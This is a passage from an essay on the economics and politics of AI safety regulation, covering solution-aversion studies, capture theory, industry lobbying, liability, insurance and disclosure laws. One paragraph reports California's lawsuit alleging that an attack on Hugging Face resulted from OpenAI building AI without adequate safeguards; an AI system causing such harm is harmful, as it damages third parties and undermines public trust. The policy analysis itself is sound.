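Psychologists have tested whether people who dislike a solution are less willing to believe in the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. In one experiment, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of the Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was government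 regulation, such as a carbon tax, and 55% accepted it when the policy relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to the Democrats.

The crime study found a similar effect on the left. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent home break-ins if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 30 Republicans had read each version of the climate policy, for example, the true difference could plausibly have been from 10 to 56 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published an exact replication. Campbell and Kay took part in the nearest large test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points,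 and the effects differed little between the parties. A 33-point effect on Republicans alone now looks much too large to be typical.

Surveys also show a link between people's beliefs about a problem and their attitudes to its remedies, but either could cause the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change were more likely to support climate policies, and noted that disliking the policies might weaken the belief. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that about 60% of people who thought current rules too lax were strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules appropriate. The obvious explanation is that worried people want stricter rules.

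Although Campbell and Kay did not test economists, their work makes it plausible that an economist who dislikes regulation would judge AI to be safer for that reason, and equally plausible that someone who likes regulation would exaggerate the danger. Researchers could test this by giving economists the same evidence about AI but different remedies, such as a licensing agency for one group and compulsory insurance for the other. If the two groups gave different probabilities of catastrophe, the remedy would be affecting their judgment of the risk.

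### What public choice predicts about AI

Safety rules for AI would impose costs on a few companies and spread benefits over everyone. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and would be worth $50 to each of 340 million Americans. The $17 billion in benefits would exceed the $10 billion in costs. But each company would gain by spending up to $2 billion to defeat the rule, while few voters would do much for $50. Stigler's reasoning implies that governments would adopt too few rules of this kind. Leigh also argued in his Australian Treasury lecture that people not yet born have the most to lose from extinction but cannot vote, buy insurance or sue.

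AI companies also want government help with what they buy. Stigler noted that airlines lobbied for subsidies to airports, and data centers need electricity much as airlines need airports. Guerra and Khlaaf write that AI laboratories' claims about urgent energy needs have put "unprecedented pressure" on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety principles. Some of those principles may be too strict, given the comparison with coal. Even so, in this case a concentrated industry is pushing for looser safety rules instead of rules that keep out competitors.

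Capture theory can explain both burdensome licenses and weak rules, which makes it hard to refute. Good evidence against it would be a strict rule that the leading companies opposed and that did not protect them from rivals.

The industry has spent money on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A follower of Yandle might suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors more than itself, but the company may simply believe that AI is dangerous.

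This spending bought less than Stigler might have expected. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections while groups that favored safety did well. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Stigler's argument depends on voters not paying attention, but many were paying attention to AI. In an October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was moving too quickly. However, Transformer saw little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and companies can keep lobbying long after an election.

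Federal policy so far fits the theory better. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors can find problems, but a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous.

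California has been tougher. On November 16 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A state's lawsuit against a powerful company on behalf of the public is hard to reconcile with a strict version of capture theory. But the lawsuit followed an attack with an identifiable victim, and officials have much less to gain from preventing a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

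### Liability, insurance and disclosure

Economists who distrust regulators often prefer to make companies liable for the damage they cause. A court doesn't have to foresee how AI will develop, and the company, which knows most about its own system, decides how to make it safer. Liability also avoids a problem that Law & Liberty identifies in licensing, where officials become too cautious because they are blamed if an AI they approved causes trouble.

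But liability deters a company much less when it is judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. If $1 trillion of damage would bankrupt a company, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to keep the damage from reaching $10 trillion. After extinction, there would be no court to hear the case and nobody to compensate.

The nuclear industry shows how liability works when the possible damage is very large. In 1957 private insurers would cover an American reactor for only $60 million, so Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident and had the government cover most of that sum. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government had to take over the plant's owner, and it later estimated the total cost of the accident at about $190 billion.

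Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies, as they once inspected steam boilers. But the firms that insure the world's insurers have less than $1 trillion of capital between them, so they could not cover a $10 trillion disaster either. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge extra for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a certain kind of AI failure usually causes $100 million of damage but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. A court could add about $10 billion to the damages for each small accident, which a $100 billion company could pay. The company would then have a reason to prevent the disaster. However, the court would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and if that chance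 were one in a million, the right addition would be only $10 million. A judge would face the same disagreement about probabilities as everyone else. The method also works only if small accidents happen before the catastrophe.

Disclosure rules require less of officials. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Those fines are very small for companies of this size, as public choice theory would predict. But Stigler thought industries would have less influence if citizens could get information more easily. Published reports allow outsiders such as METR to find weaknesses in a company's arguments, and journalists and voters can then learn about those weaknesses without studying AI themselves.

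*Radical Optionality* recommends that governments prepare to respond competently to a wide range of futures instead of relying on uncertain predictions about how AI will develop. This could appeal to economists who dislike regulation, because training experts and collecting information need not restrict what companies build. Officials would also depend less on the companies for information, although experts who hope to work for those companies later might still be reluctant to challenge them.
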